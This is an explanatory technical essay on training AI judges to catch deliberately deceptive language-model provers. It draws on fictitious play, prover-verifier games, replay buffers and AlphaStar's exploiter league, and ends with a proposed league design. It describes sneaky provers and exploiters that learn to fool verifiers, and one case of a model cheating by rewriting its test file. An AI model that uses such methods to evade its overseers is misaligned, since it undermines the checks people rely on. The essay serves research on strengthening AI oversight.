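Fictitious play gives every past opponent the same weight, however useful it is. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, let the weights depend on results. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts with one strategy per player and repeats these steps:

1. Play every strategy in one pool against every strategy in the other and record the average payoffs in a table.
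2. Treat the table as a small game and solve it for a mixture over each pool.
3. Train a new agent for each player by reinforcement learning, as an approximate best response to the other player's mixture, and add it to the pool.

Several older methods differ only in step 2. Iterated best response puts all the weight on the newest finished opponent and is close to ordinary co-training. Fictitious play weights all finished opponents equally. Double oracle takes its weights from an equilibrium of the table.

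Double oracle works quickly in the two-style game. Suppose the judge starts by looking for tell A and the deceiver starts by writing in style A. The deceiver adds style B, and the table's equilibrium puts all the deceiver's weight on it. The judge then adds the strategy of looking for tell B, and the equilibrium becomes an even split on both sides. Checking catches 70% against that split, so the judge adds checking, and the next equilibrium puts all the judge's weight on it. This takes three expansions of the pools, while fictitious play's average judge needs well over a hundred rounds to get near the same worst case.

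Lanctot and colleagues note that double oracle may have to list every strategy before it finishes, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. It also trains each new agent only against strategies in the current equilibrium, so the agent may not know how to handle the others. Fictitious play, on the other hand, can produce the same best response repeatedly. Lanctot and colleagues compromise by giving every strategy in the pool a minimum weight.

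For a judge, the minimum weight would preserve some practice against old deceivers that would otherwise get little or no weight in the current mixture. PSRO's solution is still a mixture over the pool, so deploying only the newest judge would also discard it here. The payoff table would be useful on its own too, because it would immediately show if a judge catches recent deceivers but misses old ones.

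### Where a judge departs from the theorem

The theory requires best responses that are exact, or whose errors shrink to zero. Random errors may not do much harm. When Heinrich and Silver added noise to the best responses in an exact version of fictitious play, more noise made the results worse, but they still improved over time. A judge's errors may be systematic, however. If training always finds tells and never finds checking, the judge is in effect playing a game without that third strategy, and the value of that game is 50%. The average judge then converges to 50%, and the developer can't tell from the training results that 70% was possible. Similarly, if the deceiver's training never discovers a style, that style is missing from the average deceiver, and the judge gets no protection against it.

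The requirement that the game be finite is less of a problem in principle, because a network's weights have limited precision and so the number of possible judges is finite. Mathematicians have also extended the convergence proof to some games with infinitely many strategies. But there are so many possible judges that Robinson's bound on the speed of convergence is useless. Her theorem also assumes that the payoffs are known exactly, whereas a developer estimates them from a limited set of labelled questions. Even a perfect equilibrium on those questions would not show how well the judge does on others.

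The zero-sum assumption can be relaxed somewhat. The rewards that Juneja and colleagues use for wrong steps don't sum to zero, but the deceiver's reward is always half of one minus the judge's, so each player has the same incentives as in a zero-sum game. Adding a fixed set of honest answers doesn't change the deceiver's best responses either, because the deceiver can't influence the judge's score on those answers. The penalty that Juneja and colleagues use for a step that is still correct does break the zero-sum pattern, because the deceiver gets −1 whatever the judge decides, but this matters less once the deceiver reliably writes wrong steps.

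A helpful prover that learns is a bigger problem, because it and the judge both gain when the judge accepts a correct answer. Anil and colleagues reward their prover for a "yes" verdict whatever the truth, so it is the judge's partner when "yes" is right and its opponent otherwise. Kirchner and colleagues have one model play both partner and opponent. Fictitious play converges in games where all players have the same interests, as Moon recounts, and in zero-sum games, but no general theorem covers mixtures of the two. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes a non-zero-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors, found by Lloyd Shapley in 1964, in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) reports that fictitious play can fail even with two strategies per player if ties break the wrong way. These results don't prove that training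 with a helpful prover will fail, but Robinson's theorem gives no reason to expect it to succeed.

### A judge that commits first

Fictitious play looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. This treats the players as choosing simultaneously, but a deployed judge's weights are fixed before other models train against it. The matching solution for that case is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader chooses and commits to a strategy, taking into account that the follower will play a best response to it.

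Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of their game, which differ in who chooses first and in when the players see the problem. They wanted a judge that some prover can convince of every true "yes" and that no prover can convince of a false one. If the judge commits first, before seeing the problem, the equilibria are exactly the arrangements with both properties. This is because a judge that commits to accepting only valid proofs will receive them whenever they exist, so it gains nothing by accepting weaker ones.

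If the prover and judge choose their strategies simultaneously, the good arrangements are still equilibria, but so are some bad ones. For example, if the judge ignores the prover's messages, the prover gains nothing by writing good proofs, and as long as the messages are worthless, the judge is right to ignore them. Fictitious play that starts in this equilibrium can stay there forever. The outcome is even worse if the prover commits first, because its best strategy is then to send messages that reveal nothing about the answer.

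Kirchner and colleagues proved a similar theorem, under weaker conditions on the rewards, for their own game in which the judge leads. The theorem assumes that provers can implement any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't fit this assumption and that training isn't guaranteed to find the equilibrium.

Whether averaging over past opponents trains the judge toward the right strategy depends on the helpful prover. Without one, the game can be zero-sum, and a judge that may randomize then loses nothing by committing first. In that case, the average judge of fictitious play approaches the best strategy to commit to. Randomizing matters because, in a game with two styles and no checking, a judge that commits to an even mixture of tells catches half of all lies, while one that commits to a single tell catches none. So the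 guarantee carries over to a judge that commits first only if the developer deploys the average judge rather than the latest checkpoint. With a helpful prover that learns, averaging aims at Nash equilibria in general, including the one where the judge ignores the provers.

Fictitious play also bases the judge's choice only on past lies. In round 5 of the two-style game, it picks the tell for style B because that tell would have caught 75% of them. A judge that modeled the deceiver's response would predict style A and choose checking, which is the better option.

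Kirchner and colleagues' training method has some features of both fictitious play and a Stackelberg game. In each round, they train a new verifier from the same starting point on solutions from the initial prover and all earlier rounds, then train the prover against that verifier alone. The verifier's training resembles fictitious play because it responds to a mixture of past provers, while the prover responds only to the current verifier, as a Stackelberg follower would. But the verifier isn't a Stackelberg leader, even though it moves first, because its training doesn't account for how the prover will respond.

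In the two-style game, a judge trained this way still relapses into relying on tells, but for only one round at a time, compared with seven or eight under fictitious play. The relapses are shorter because the deceiver reacts immediately to the latest judge, and its next lie brings the more common style back below 70% of the pool. However, Robinson's theorem doesn't cover this hybrid, and a developer who stops training during a relapse still gets a judge that relies on a tell.

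## Does training on a deceiver's past versions make a judge more robust?

Keeping old versions of the deceiver is the simplest way to vary a judge's opponents, because training produces those versions anyway. There is some evidence that training on them stops a judge from forgetting old tricks, but much less that it prepares the judge for new ones. The best-known experiment with the method can't separate the effect of old deceivers from the effect of training on any deceiver at all.

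### How the prover-verifier game uses past provers

That experiment is the prover-verifier game of Kirchner and colleagues. Their models belong to the GPT-4 family and work on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers split the problems into two halves, one for training the verifier and one for training the prover, so the two models never trained on the same problem. Each round then runs as follows:

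1. The researchers reset the verifier to its initial weights. Only the mixture of solutions for training it changes from round to round.
2. They collect several solutions to each of the verifier's problems. In round 0, all of these come from the base prover, which is the prover before any training in the game. In later rounds, solutions from all earlier rounds' provers replace some of them, with an equal share for each earlier round. Every prover supplies as many correct solutions as incorrect ones.
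3. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem.
4. The researchers reset the prover as well, then train it by reinforcement learning against the new verifier, which stays frozen. An instruction gives the prover a helpful or a sneaky role at random. The sneaky instruction asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
5. In the main run, this training stops once the sneaky role's wrong solutions convince the verifier as well as the helpful role's correct ones. The new prover then joins the mixture for the next round.

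In step 3, the verifier $V$ gives each solution a score. For a problem $x$ with a correct solution $z^+$ and an incorrect solution $z^-$, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(V(x,z^{+})-V(x,z^{-})\big)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the correct solution pulls ahead. A small extra penalty keeps the scores centred on zero.

Every round uses the same number of solutions per problem and the same amount of verifier training, so a later verifier can't do better just because it has seen more examples. But each prover added to the mixture leaves a smaller share for the others. If the base prover kept half of the mixture, for example, the newest prover would supply 50% of the solutions in round 1 and only 12.5% in round 4.

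### How well the verifiers resisted attack

The model needed more training in its sneaky role to fool later verifiers, but this doesn't prove that the verifiers had improved. The same model also played the helpful role, and that training might have made it worse at being sneaky. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers, which were only ever sneaky, against verifiers from five rounds.

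Each attacker had one of three rewards. The first was the reward from the main run, and the second was the alternative with a fixed penalty for solutions that don't suit the role. An attacker with either of these succeeded once 95% of its solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third reward was the verifier's score, whether or not the solution was correct. An attacker with this reward succeeded once its accuracy fell below 20%.

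All three kinds of attacker needed more steps against later verifiers, but the results depended heavily on the verifier's size, measured by the computing power used in its initial training:

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three kinds of attacker could still find exploits until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attacker succeeded within 8,000 steps after round 0 |
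| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust over the rounds |

The last result is surprising because one might expect a bigger judge to be safer. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover very similar to its verifier can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes. They also acknowledge that poorly chosen training settings could explain the result.

These verifiers had trained only on provers with the main run's reward, yet they also became harder for attackers with the other two rewards to fool. This is encouraging, because a judge that had learned only one deceiver's tells probably wouldn't have improved against those attackers. However, the attackers came from the same model family as the provers, so they may well have shared some of their tells.

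Results were less encouraging in a variant of the game where the prover had no assigned role and earned only the verifier's score. The verifier trained on solutions from checkpoints throughout each earlier run. Later verifiers were generally harder to exploit in the same way, but when the researchers attacked them using the other two rewards, robustness only sometimes rose over the rounds. So a judge can get better at resisting the kind of deceiver in its pool without reliably improving against other kinds.

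Kirchner and colleagues also had each verifier pick the best solution from a set in which half the solutions were correct. Later verifiers picked correct solutions more often. But each verifier chose among solutions written by the helpful prover from its own round. Those provers were learning to write solutions that are easier to check, so the improvement could have come from either the verifier or the prover.

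### Was it the history that helped?

None of these results compares a verifier trained on all past provers with one trained only on the latest prover. Kirchner and colleagues report no run that used only the latest prover. Their later verifiers differ from their earlier ones in at least two ways. They train on more provers, and the newest of those provers has trained against a tougher verifier. Either difference could explain the increase in robustness.

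The verifier at 1/100 of the prover's size resisted every attack from round 1 onward. Its training data in round 1 came from only the base prover and the round 0 prover, so it had just one past deceiver to train on, and a long history can't explain its robustness. The change from round 0 to round 1 was that the verifier saw deliberately misleading solutions for the first time. It may have become even more robust afterwards, but the attacks stopped at 8,000 steps, so any further gain would not have been visible.

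The smaller verifier, at 1/1,000, is more likely to have benefited from past rounds because it kept improving over several of them. But the researchers tuned the share of solutions from each round at this size, and they chose the shares according to whether robustness increased from round to round, so the increase probably looks better here than it would with an untuned mixture. They then used the same shares for other sizes, which may have put the verifier as large as the prover at a disadvantage.

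### What happens without the history

Researchers first ran into the forgetting problem with image generators. A generator can cycle through different kinds of image, and a discriminator that sees only the latest ones forgets how to recognize the others. The usual remedy is to keep training the discriminator on a store of past outputs, called a replay buffer.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method that trains a single language model in two roles. As the policy, the model answers a question. As the critic, it compares that answer with an expert's and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. Half of the critic's examples use the policy's current answers, and the other half use answers from a buffer of everything the policy has written so far. The paper also tests what happens without the buffer.

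On DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 41.3% accuracy with the full method and 35.4% without the buffer. Training the model to imitate the expert answers gave 35.7%, so the method had no advantage over imitation once the buffer was removed. Cai and colleagues also removed four other components one at a time, including the option of a tie and the critic's written reasoning, but none of these changes lowered accuracy as much.

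Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 training steps. The researchers infer that the policy was cycling through patterns that each fooled the critic for a while, much as the deceiver does under ordinary co-training in the two-style game. Eventually the critic declared a tie every time, and the policy stopped learning. This happened partly because the critic earned 1 for identifying the expert, 0 for picking the wrong answer and 0.55 for a tie. Guessing earns 0.5 on average, and any critic that is right less than 55% of the time earns more by always declaring a tie.

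RARO's critic learns from labels that mark an answer's source rather than its correctness. On DeepMath, the two kinds of label nearly coincide, because the expert answer is just the correct final answer and an answer that differs from it is usually wrong. This makes the experiment more relevant to judges than most work on discriminators. But the critic always sees the correct answer, and a deployed judge would not.

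The bigger limitation is that the 41.3% and 35.4% measure how well the policy solves problems, and so measure the critic only indirectly. Cai and colleagues tested the full method's critic more directly by having it choose among 16 of the policy's answers in a knockout tournament, which raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.6% to 53.6%. The ablation doesn't report this figure for a critic trained without the buffer, though that comparison would be more informative about judges. The reported margins of error, slightly under two percentage points, come from resampling the test problems, so they don't cover differences between training runs.

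A buffer doesn't guarantee stability either. When the researchers trained a larger model to write poetry, the rewards of both roles kept swinging even with the buffer. They note this might partly reflect real ambiguity, since many styles of poem can be equally good.

### How much of the past to keep

Other recent methods store history differently. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes VARL, which trains a model to pass an automatic check, such as a set of tests for code, while writing the way people do. The model's reward is zero if its output fails the check and otherwise equals a discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the output. Half of the model-written examples used to train the discriminator come from a buffer of the most recent outputs that passed the check, and half come from a buffer holding a roughly uniform random sample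 of all outputs that have ever passed.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use two buffers but divide them by label, with positive examples of reasoning in one and negative examples in the other. They keep only the 50 most recent batches in a run with 400 steps of adversarial training.

A made-up example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a deceiver discovers a trick at step 31, uses it for every lie until step 50 and then drops it. The table gives the trick's share of the lies in the judge's training data at three later points. It assumes each step adds the same number of lies and the judge samples evenly from each buffer.

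| What the judge trains on | Step 60 | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current outputs only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The last 50 steps | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Half current or recent outputs, half everything so far | 17% | 5% | 2.5% |

A short memory works well at first, but it eventually drops every example of the trick, so the deceiver could bring the trick back at step 101. A full memory keeps the examples, but they become a smaller share of the training data. By step 400, a judge that ignores the trick misses only 2.5% of the lies it trains on, which may be too few for training to correct. A trick that the judge catches quickly also leaves few examples, because the deceiver soon abandons it. Weighting each past trick equally would solve this, but the developer would first have to work out which outputs use the same trick.

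We can't tell from either paper how much its buffers helped. Fanconi and colleagues leave theirs in place in their ablations. In their main analysis, Damani and colleagues change the reward formula and the discriminator's input but not its memory. One of their experiments does look like a case where memory helped. The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code, and it could cheat by rewriting the file that tested its solution. Cheating rose around step 30, then fell back to nearly zero as the discriminator apparently learned to recognize it. The final rate was about 1%, compared with more than 96% for models trained on the test results alone. But a discriminator without a long memory might have done just as well, because cheating remained an easy way to pass the tests and any relapse would have produced new examples for it to learn from.

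Both papers offer clearer evidence that training a judge on past outputs doesn't stop it from relying on superficial clues. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator whole stories to read, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. Including old stories didn't fix this, presumably because length was a useful clue for both old and new stories. Training became more stable when the discriminator was instead given short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone.

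Fanconi and colleagues made the critic rely less on tells by labeling the model's reasoning as positive whenever it reached the same answer as the expert, rather than always labeling it as negative. On grade-school mathematics, this raised the accuracy of the model trained against the critic from 31% to 56%, and the correlation between the critic's reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47.

They then added corrupted copies of the expert's reasoning as negative examples, so that the expert's style also appeared in both positive and negative examples. The reward's correlation with correctness rose further, to 0.54, and its correlation with formatting fell to 0.11. These changes made the writer's identity less predictive of the label, which training on more of the deceiver's past versions would not do by itself.

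### Judges trained on older and newer models

A pool of past deceivers contains only tricks that some deceiver has already used, but a deployed judge will face models newer than any in its pool. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well judges handle newer models. It used ordinary language models that were not rewarded for deception, so its results are about honest mistakes.

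The researchers divided nine models into two groups. The four older, weaker models solved between 17% and 26% of a set of competition-style mathematics problems, while the five newer, stronger ones solved between 42% and 50%. They then trained each judge to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a judge couldn't find the correct one by recognizing which model wrote it, though it could still learn what each model's mistakes typically look like.

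Singh and colleagues trained judges from three base models with three training methods, which gives nine combinations. In each case they trained one judge on answers from the older group and another on answers from the newer group. On questions that were not in the training data, the mathematics results were:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Judges trained on older models, tested on newer and older answers | Less accurate on newer answers in all nine cases |
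| Both kinds of judge, tested on newer answers | Judges trained on newer models did better in all nine cases, by up to 7.6 percentage points |
| Judges trained on newer models, tested on older and newer answers | Less accurate on older answers in eight of nine cases |
| Both kinds of judge, tested on older answers | Judges trained on newer models did slightly worse in some cases and better in others |

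Judges seem to do best on answers like the ones they trained on, even when knowing who wrote an answer doesn't help predict whether it is correct. If stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch, that could explain the first row, but not the third, where judges trained on newer models find the newer answers easier.

The second and fourth rows matter most for a developer deciding which deceivers to keep. Training on newer answers gave a consistent advantage on newer answers and at most a small disadvantage on older ones. If deceivers follow the same pattern, the latest version is the most useful one to keep, and a judge trained on it will handle many of the older versions without training on them. But a deceiver that adapts to the judge could deliberately return to an old trick, which the models in this study had no reason to do.

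The researchers also trained judges on the older models and then on the newer ones. For two of the three base models, the resulting judge did about as well on newer answers as one trained only on newer models. Two of the three also did better on older answers than judges trained only on newer models, while the third did worse. So training in sequence didn't generally make the judges forget, at least with only one change of opponent. These judges had two stages of training, though, and the extra practice may account for some of their success. Training a judge on both groups at once would have been closer to training it against a pool of past deceivers.

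Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions they had not trained on than on familiar questions with new answers. The largest of the three base models had the biggest drops. Saving more versions of a deceiver won't help much with this if they all write about the same questions.

### Why past versions may be near-copies

A hundred checkpoints from one training run may amount to only a few different opponents, because each training step changes the deceiver only slightly and neighbouring checkpoints write almost the same things. Kirchner and colleagues partly avoid this by restarting the prover in every round. But each new prover begins with the same weights and instructions, and a small penalty discourages it from moving far from its starting point, so different provers may still find the same trick.

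Training also does little to change the deceiver while its current trick works. In the twelve rounds of the two-style game, the deceiver changes style only twice, and the twelve saved versions use just two styles. Saving the deceiver more often would give the judge more examples but no new styles.

The wrong solutions shown by Kirchner and colleagues suggest that their provers did change in at least one respect. An early solution is supposed to calculate how many glasses of lemonade a boy has left after he makes 120 and sells 60% of them, but it rambles about the meaning of the word "lemonade", the boy's relatives and fate. A later one works out the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon of paint covers 400. It is orderly but gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the buyers pay for four gallons instead of three.

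GPT-4's ratings of small portions of the solutions showed the same trend. Over the rounds, the average portion became more valid while the worst portion stayed very poor, so the errors were becoming more isolated. People also caught fewer of the later sneaky solutions, but that result comes from a pilot study with ten participants who saw the rounds in order over a month, and tiredness or practice could have affected it.

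If deceivers mostly progress like this, from clumsy lies to subtle ones, their old versions add little. A judge that can find one wrong division in a tidy solution should have no trouble with the lemonade example. Old versions are more valuable if the deceiver returns to earlier strategies, as the policy in RARO seems to have done without the buffer. A developer can find out which is happening by regularly testing the current judge on old lies. If the judge still catches them, it hasn't forgotten them, so a replay buffer has no forgetting to fix.

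A judge that passes that test could still be fooled by a deceiver built from another model. All the saved versions descend from the same base model, and they may share habits that training against the judge has not removed. If the judge relies on those habits to catch them, it may miss a deceiver that lacks them.

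## How does a league with exploiters work, and what would one for judges look like?

A league trains exploiters to look for new weaknesses, then adds them to the pool of past deceivers that the main agent practises against. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used a league to train AlphaStar, which was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

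### Three kinds of agent

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other. Many of its strategies beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that trains only against its latest self can cycle through these strategies without improving overall. Much the same can happen to the judge and the deceiver under ordinary co-training.

Every agent in the league starts as a copy of a model trained to imitate human players. The agents differ in which opponents they play, when a frozen copy of them joins the pool, and whether they then restart from the imitation model.

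| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Beat everyone | Beat the current main agents | Beat the whole pool |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% the whole pool, 15% old opponents that now cause trouble | Current main agents, or earlier versions of them | The whole pool |
| When a copy joins the pool | Every 2 billion steps | After winning over 70% of games against every main agent, or after 4 billion steps | After winning over 70% of games against everyone in the pool, or after 2 billion steps |
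| Reset to the imitation model | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with 25% probability |

The 15% share goes to past main exploiters and to past main agents that the agent can no longer beat. If there are none, the agent uses that share for self-play too. A main exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games against a current main agent also practises on older, easier versions, because it would learn little from losing all the time.

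Resets keep the exploiters varied. An exploiter that trained without resets would probably keep refining one strategy, whereas one that starts over may find another. Even a reckless early attack that any prepared opponent could stop is worth finding if the main agent isn't prepared for it. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the pool can beat, and main exploiters don't target them, so they too can be narrow.

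The full run trained 12 agents at once: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the game's three playable races. After 44 days the pool held almost 900 frozen players. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the exploiters add a lot of computation, which later designs such as *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) try to reduce.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

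Fictitious self-play draws past opponents with equal probability, so a strong agent wastes many games on opponents it almost always beats. Vinyals and colleagues instead used prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), where the chance of meeting an opponent depends on the current win rate against it. If the agent beats opponent $B$ with probability $x_B$, the chance of drawing $B$ from the pool is

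$$P(B)=\frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_{C} f(x_C)}$$

where the sum runs over every opponent $C$ in the pool. The usual choice for $f$ is $(1-x)^p$, which favours the opponents that beat the agent most often, and more strongly so as $p$ grows. The alternative, $x(1-x)$, favours evenly matched opponents. Main exploiters use it when they practise on older versions, and so do main agents that are struggling. An open-source implementation, DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, sets $p$ to 2.

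If an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, their weights with $p=2$ are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. These add up to 0.90, so the hardest opponent gets 0.64/0.90, or 71%, of the games.

| Weighting | Opponent beaten 90% | Opponent beaten 50% | Opponent beaten 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| $1-x$ | 7% | 36% | 57% |
| $(1-x)^2$ | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| $x(1-x)$ | 18% | 50% | 32% |

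With the squared weighting, the agent almost stops playing the easiest opponent, but if it forgets how to beat that opponent, it plays it more often again and can relearn. If its win rate against that opponent fell from 90% to 40%, the opponent's share of games would rise from 1% to 29%.

PFSP also makes a rare exploit count for more in training. Suppose a judge catches 95% of the lies of 99 old deceivers but only 5% of the lies of one new exploiter. Under equal sampling, the exploiter supplies 1% of the lies, and learning to catch its lies as often as the others' would raise the judge's average catch rate by less than one percentage point. Under squared weighting, the exploiter supplies 78% of the lies.

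PFSP can also correct a lopsided pool. In the two-style game, if 80% of the deceivers write in style A, equal sampling teaches the judge to look for tell A, and it catches none of the lies in style B. With squared weighting, the more style B lies the judge misses by relying on tell A, the more of them it sees in training. If the judge can mix strategies and changes gradually, it settles on checking about 92% of the time and looking for tell A the other 8%, which catches 64% of the lies in style B.

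But a judge that jumped straight from one tell to the other could still cycle. Whenever it looked only for tell A, PFSP would show it only style B, and vice versa. Robinson's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes that every past opponent has equal weight.

### What the exploiters and PFSP contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in smaller experiments, with one map, one race and at most 10 billion training steps. They gave the main agents an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, based on games against a fixed set of test agents. To measure forgetting, they found the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged this figure over the course of training. They first compared ways of choosing opponents without any exploiters:

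| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play is rated 376 points higher than fictitious self-play, but it is by far the most forgetful method. An agent trained this way typically won less than half its games against at least one of its past versions. Mixing in PFSP removed most of the forgetting, though it raised the rating by only 21 points, which by the paper's formulas means winning 51% or 52% of games against plain self-play.

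A developer who compared judges by accuracy on a fixed test set could therefore conclude that past deceivers hardly matter. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which uses a league to train agents for the card game Exploding Kittens, observes that researchers usually summarize such populations with a single rating and then use the top-rated checkpoint. A single rating would have hidden the main benefit of PFSP in AlphaStar.

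Fictitious self-play may have rated low partly because training was limited. An agent that plays many of its games against weak opponents learns more slowly, and might have caught up with more training.

The researchers then added exploiters. Besides the rating, they reported relative population performance, which compares two whole leagues. For each league, they took the mixture of agents that is hardest to exploit. The score is the expected win rate when one mixture plays the other.

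| League | Rating of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

Each kind of exploiter improves both measures, but the benefit looks much larger in the population score than in the ratings. The population score rises tenfold, while the full league's lead of 284 rating points means winning between two-thirds and three-quarters of games, depending on which of the paper's two formulas is used.

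A developer who deploys one judge needs to know how that judge alone performs in the worst case, and neither figure quite measures this. The 57 test agents behind the ratings include 20 league exploiters from AlphaStar's full training run, so main agents that had trained with league exploiters may already have faced similar opponents. The population score can improve just because the exploiters give the league more agents to choose from, even if the main agent is as exploitable as before.

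AlphaStar's results against people don't show its worst-case performance either. It played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents couldn't study it and come back with a counter-strategy. A model that trains against a judge has that opportunity.

There is better evidence that the exploiters made the pool more varied. Vinyals and colleagues looked for rock-paper-scissors cycles among the frozen players of one race, counting a cycle only if each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million cycles involved an exploiter, and about 200 involved only main agents. The exploiters outnumbered the main agents, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference.

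Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so the latest main agent was a sensible choice to deploy. In fictitious play, by contrast, the guarantee covers only the average of all the agents. The main agents also beat a growing share of 17 held-out agents that followed hand-picked human strategies. This is a fairly mild test of how the main agents would handle something new, because they had practised strategies sampled from human games.

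Much of the variety came from human play. In the small experiments, agents trained with no human data reached a rating of 149. Agents that started from the imitation model reached 1,020, and those that were also penalized for departing from human play and rewarded for following strategies sampled from human games reached 1,540. A deceiver built from a language model has a similar head start, because it has already learned from a great deal of human writing.

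### PFSP with two unlike sides

All of AlphaStar's agents play the same game, so they can all draw opponents from a single pool. A judge can only play against a deceiver, and vice versa, so a league for judges needs separate pools of judges and deceivers.

*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) used PFSP with two such pools. In its simulation, three drones with nets try to catch a fourth. Each side played half of its training episodes against the other's latest version and half against past versions, weighted by $(1-x)^2$. The table shows how often three teams of pursuers made a catch within ten seconds.

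| Pursuers' opponents in training | Against the scripted evader | Against an evader from plain self-play | Against an evader from PFSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scripted evader | 65% | 23% | 4% |
| The latest evader only | 69% | 51% | 23% |
| Latest and past evaders, by PFSP | 88% | 93% | 88% |

The pursuers trained on one scripted evader look badly specialized, while those trained by PFSP did very well even against the evader from plain self-play, which had not been in their pool. Less specialization can't fully explain this, because the PFSP team also caught the scripted evader more often than the team trained only against that evader. The PFSP team must have become better at flying and catching in general. The experiment supports using PFSP when the two sides have different roles, but it had no exploiters, so it didn't test the rest of the league.

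Gavin and Bronz also had to decide what counts as a win, because drones can crash. They gave the pursuers a score of 1 if the evader crashed by itself, 0 if the pursuers crashed or ran out of time, and an intermediate score for a catch, with faster catches scoring higher. As a result, pursuers seldom practised against evaders that tended to crash by themselves. A league for judges could treat a deceiver that accidentally gives a correct answer like an evader that crashes. It could also use the judge's stated probability for the intermediate scores, so that a lie the judge barely rejects counts as harder than one it rejects with confidence.

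### A league for judges, step by step

The following design keeps AlphaStar's roles and borrows the sampling shares of Gavin and Bronz. Nobody has tuned either for judges.

1. Collect questions with known answers and set some aside for testing. Gather right and wrong answers to them from several honest writers. Choose a base language model from which the exploiters will start, and put its first attempts at deception in the pool.
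2. Train the main judge on a fixed ratio of honest and deceptive answers. Take half of the deceptive ones from the newest deceivers and half from the whole pool. For the second half, make the chance of drawing deceiver $d$ proportional to $(1-x_d)^2$, where $x_d$ is the share of its false answers that the judge catches.
3. Freeze a copy of the judge and train a main exploiter against it, with a reward for each false answer the judge accepts. If almost nothing gets through, let the exploiter practise on older judges first.
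4. Train a league exploiter against all the past judges, with most of its practice against the judges it fools least often. A lie that works on every one of them shows a weakness that none of the training so far has fixed.
5. When an exploiter succeeds often enough or runs out of time, add a copy of it to the pool, along with a large sample of its answers. Then reset the main exploiter to the base model. Reset the league exploiter one time in four.
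6. Test the current judge on answers from every deceiver that it has not trained on, and update each $x_d$. Go back to step 2 with the same judge.
7. At intervals, test the judge on held-out deceivers that never enter the pool, and on correct answers from honest writers.

A developer could start with a smaller league. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes one for the bluffing card game Coup that has no league exploiters. It saves a copy of the leading agent every 50,000 episodes, then trains a main exploiter against the current league for another 50,000 episodes before adding the exploiter to the pool.

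The prover in Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier game is close to a main exploiter, because it restarts each round and trains only against the current verifier. The game has no league exploiters and does not sample provers by how often they fool the verifier. It also resets the verifier, while AlphaStar never resets its main agents. A reset may help the judge stop relying on signs that gave away earlier provers, but the judge then has to relearn everything else.

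### Labels, thresholds and honest answers

StarCraft's software determines who won, so AlphaStar's win rates contain no labelling errors. For a judge, each $x_d$ is only as reliable as the ground-truth labels, and PFSP can magnify labelling errors. Suppose a judge catches 99% of real lies from each of ten deceivers, but 10% of one deceiver's supposed lies are correct answers mislabelled as lies. When the judge rightly accepts these answers, each counts as a successful deception. That deceiver's catch rate appears to be 89%, so the squared weighting draws 93% of the pool's examples from it. The share of mislabelled examples rises from 1% under equal sampling to about 9%, and the judge learns to reject correct answers. If one deceiver suddenly dominates the sampling, the developer should therefore check its labels before training on it further.

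The deceiver also needs to know the correct answer so that it can avoid giving it. If it can't solve the problem, it may give the correct answer by accident or spend its training learning to solve problems. Kim and Lee handle this by telling their sneaky model the correct answer. That makes the deceiver stronger than a dishonest model that couldn't work out the answer itself, which is probably acceptable in training.

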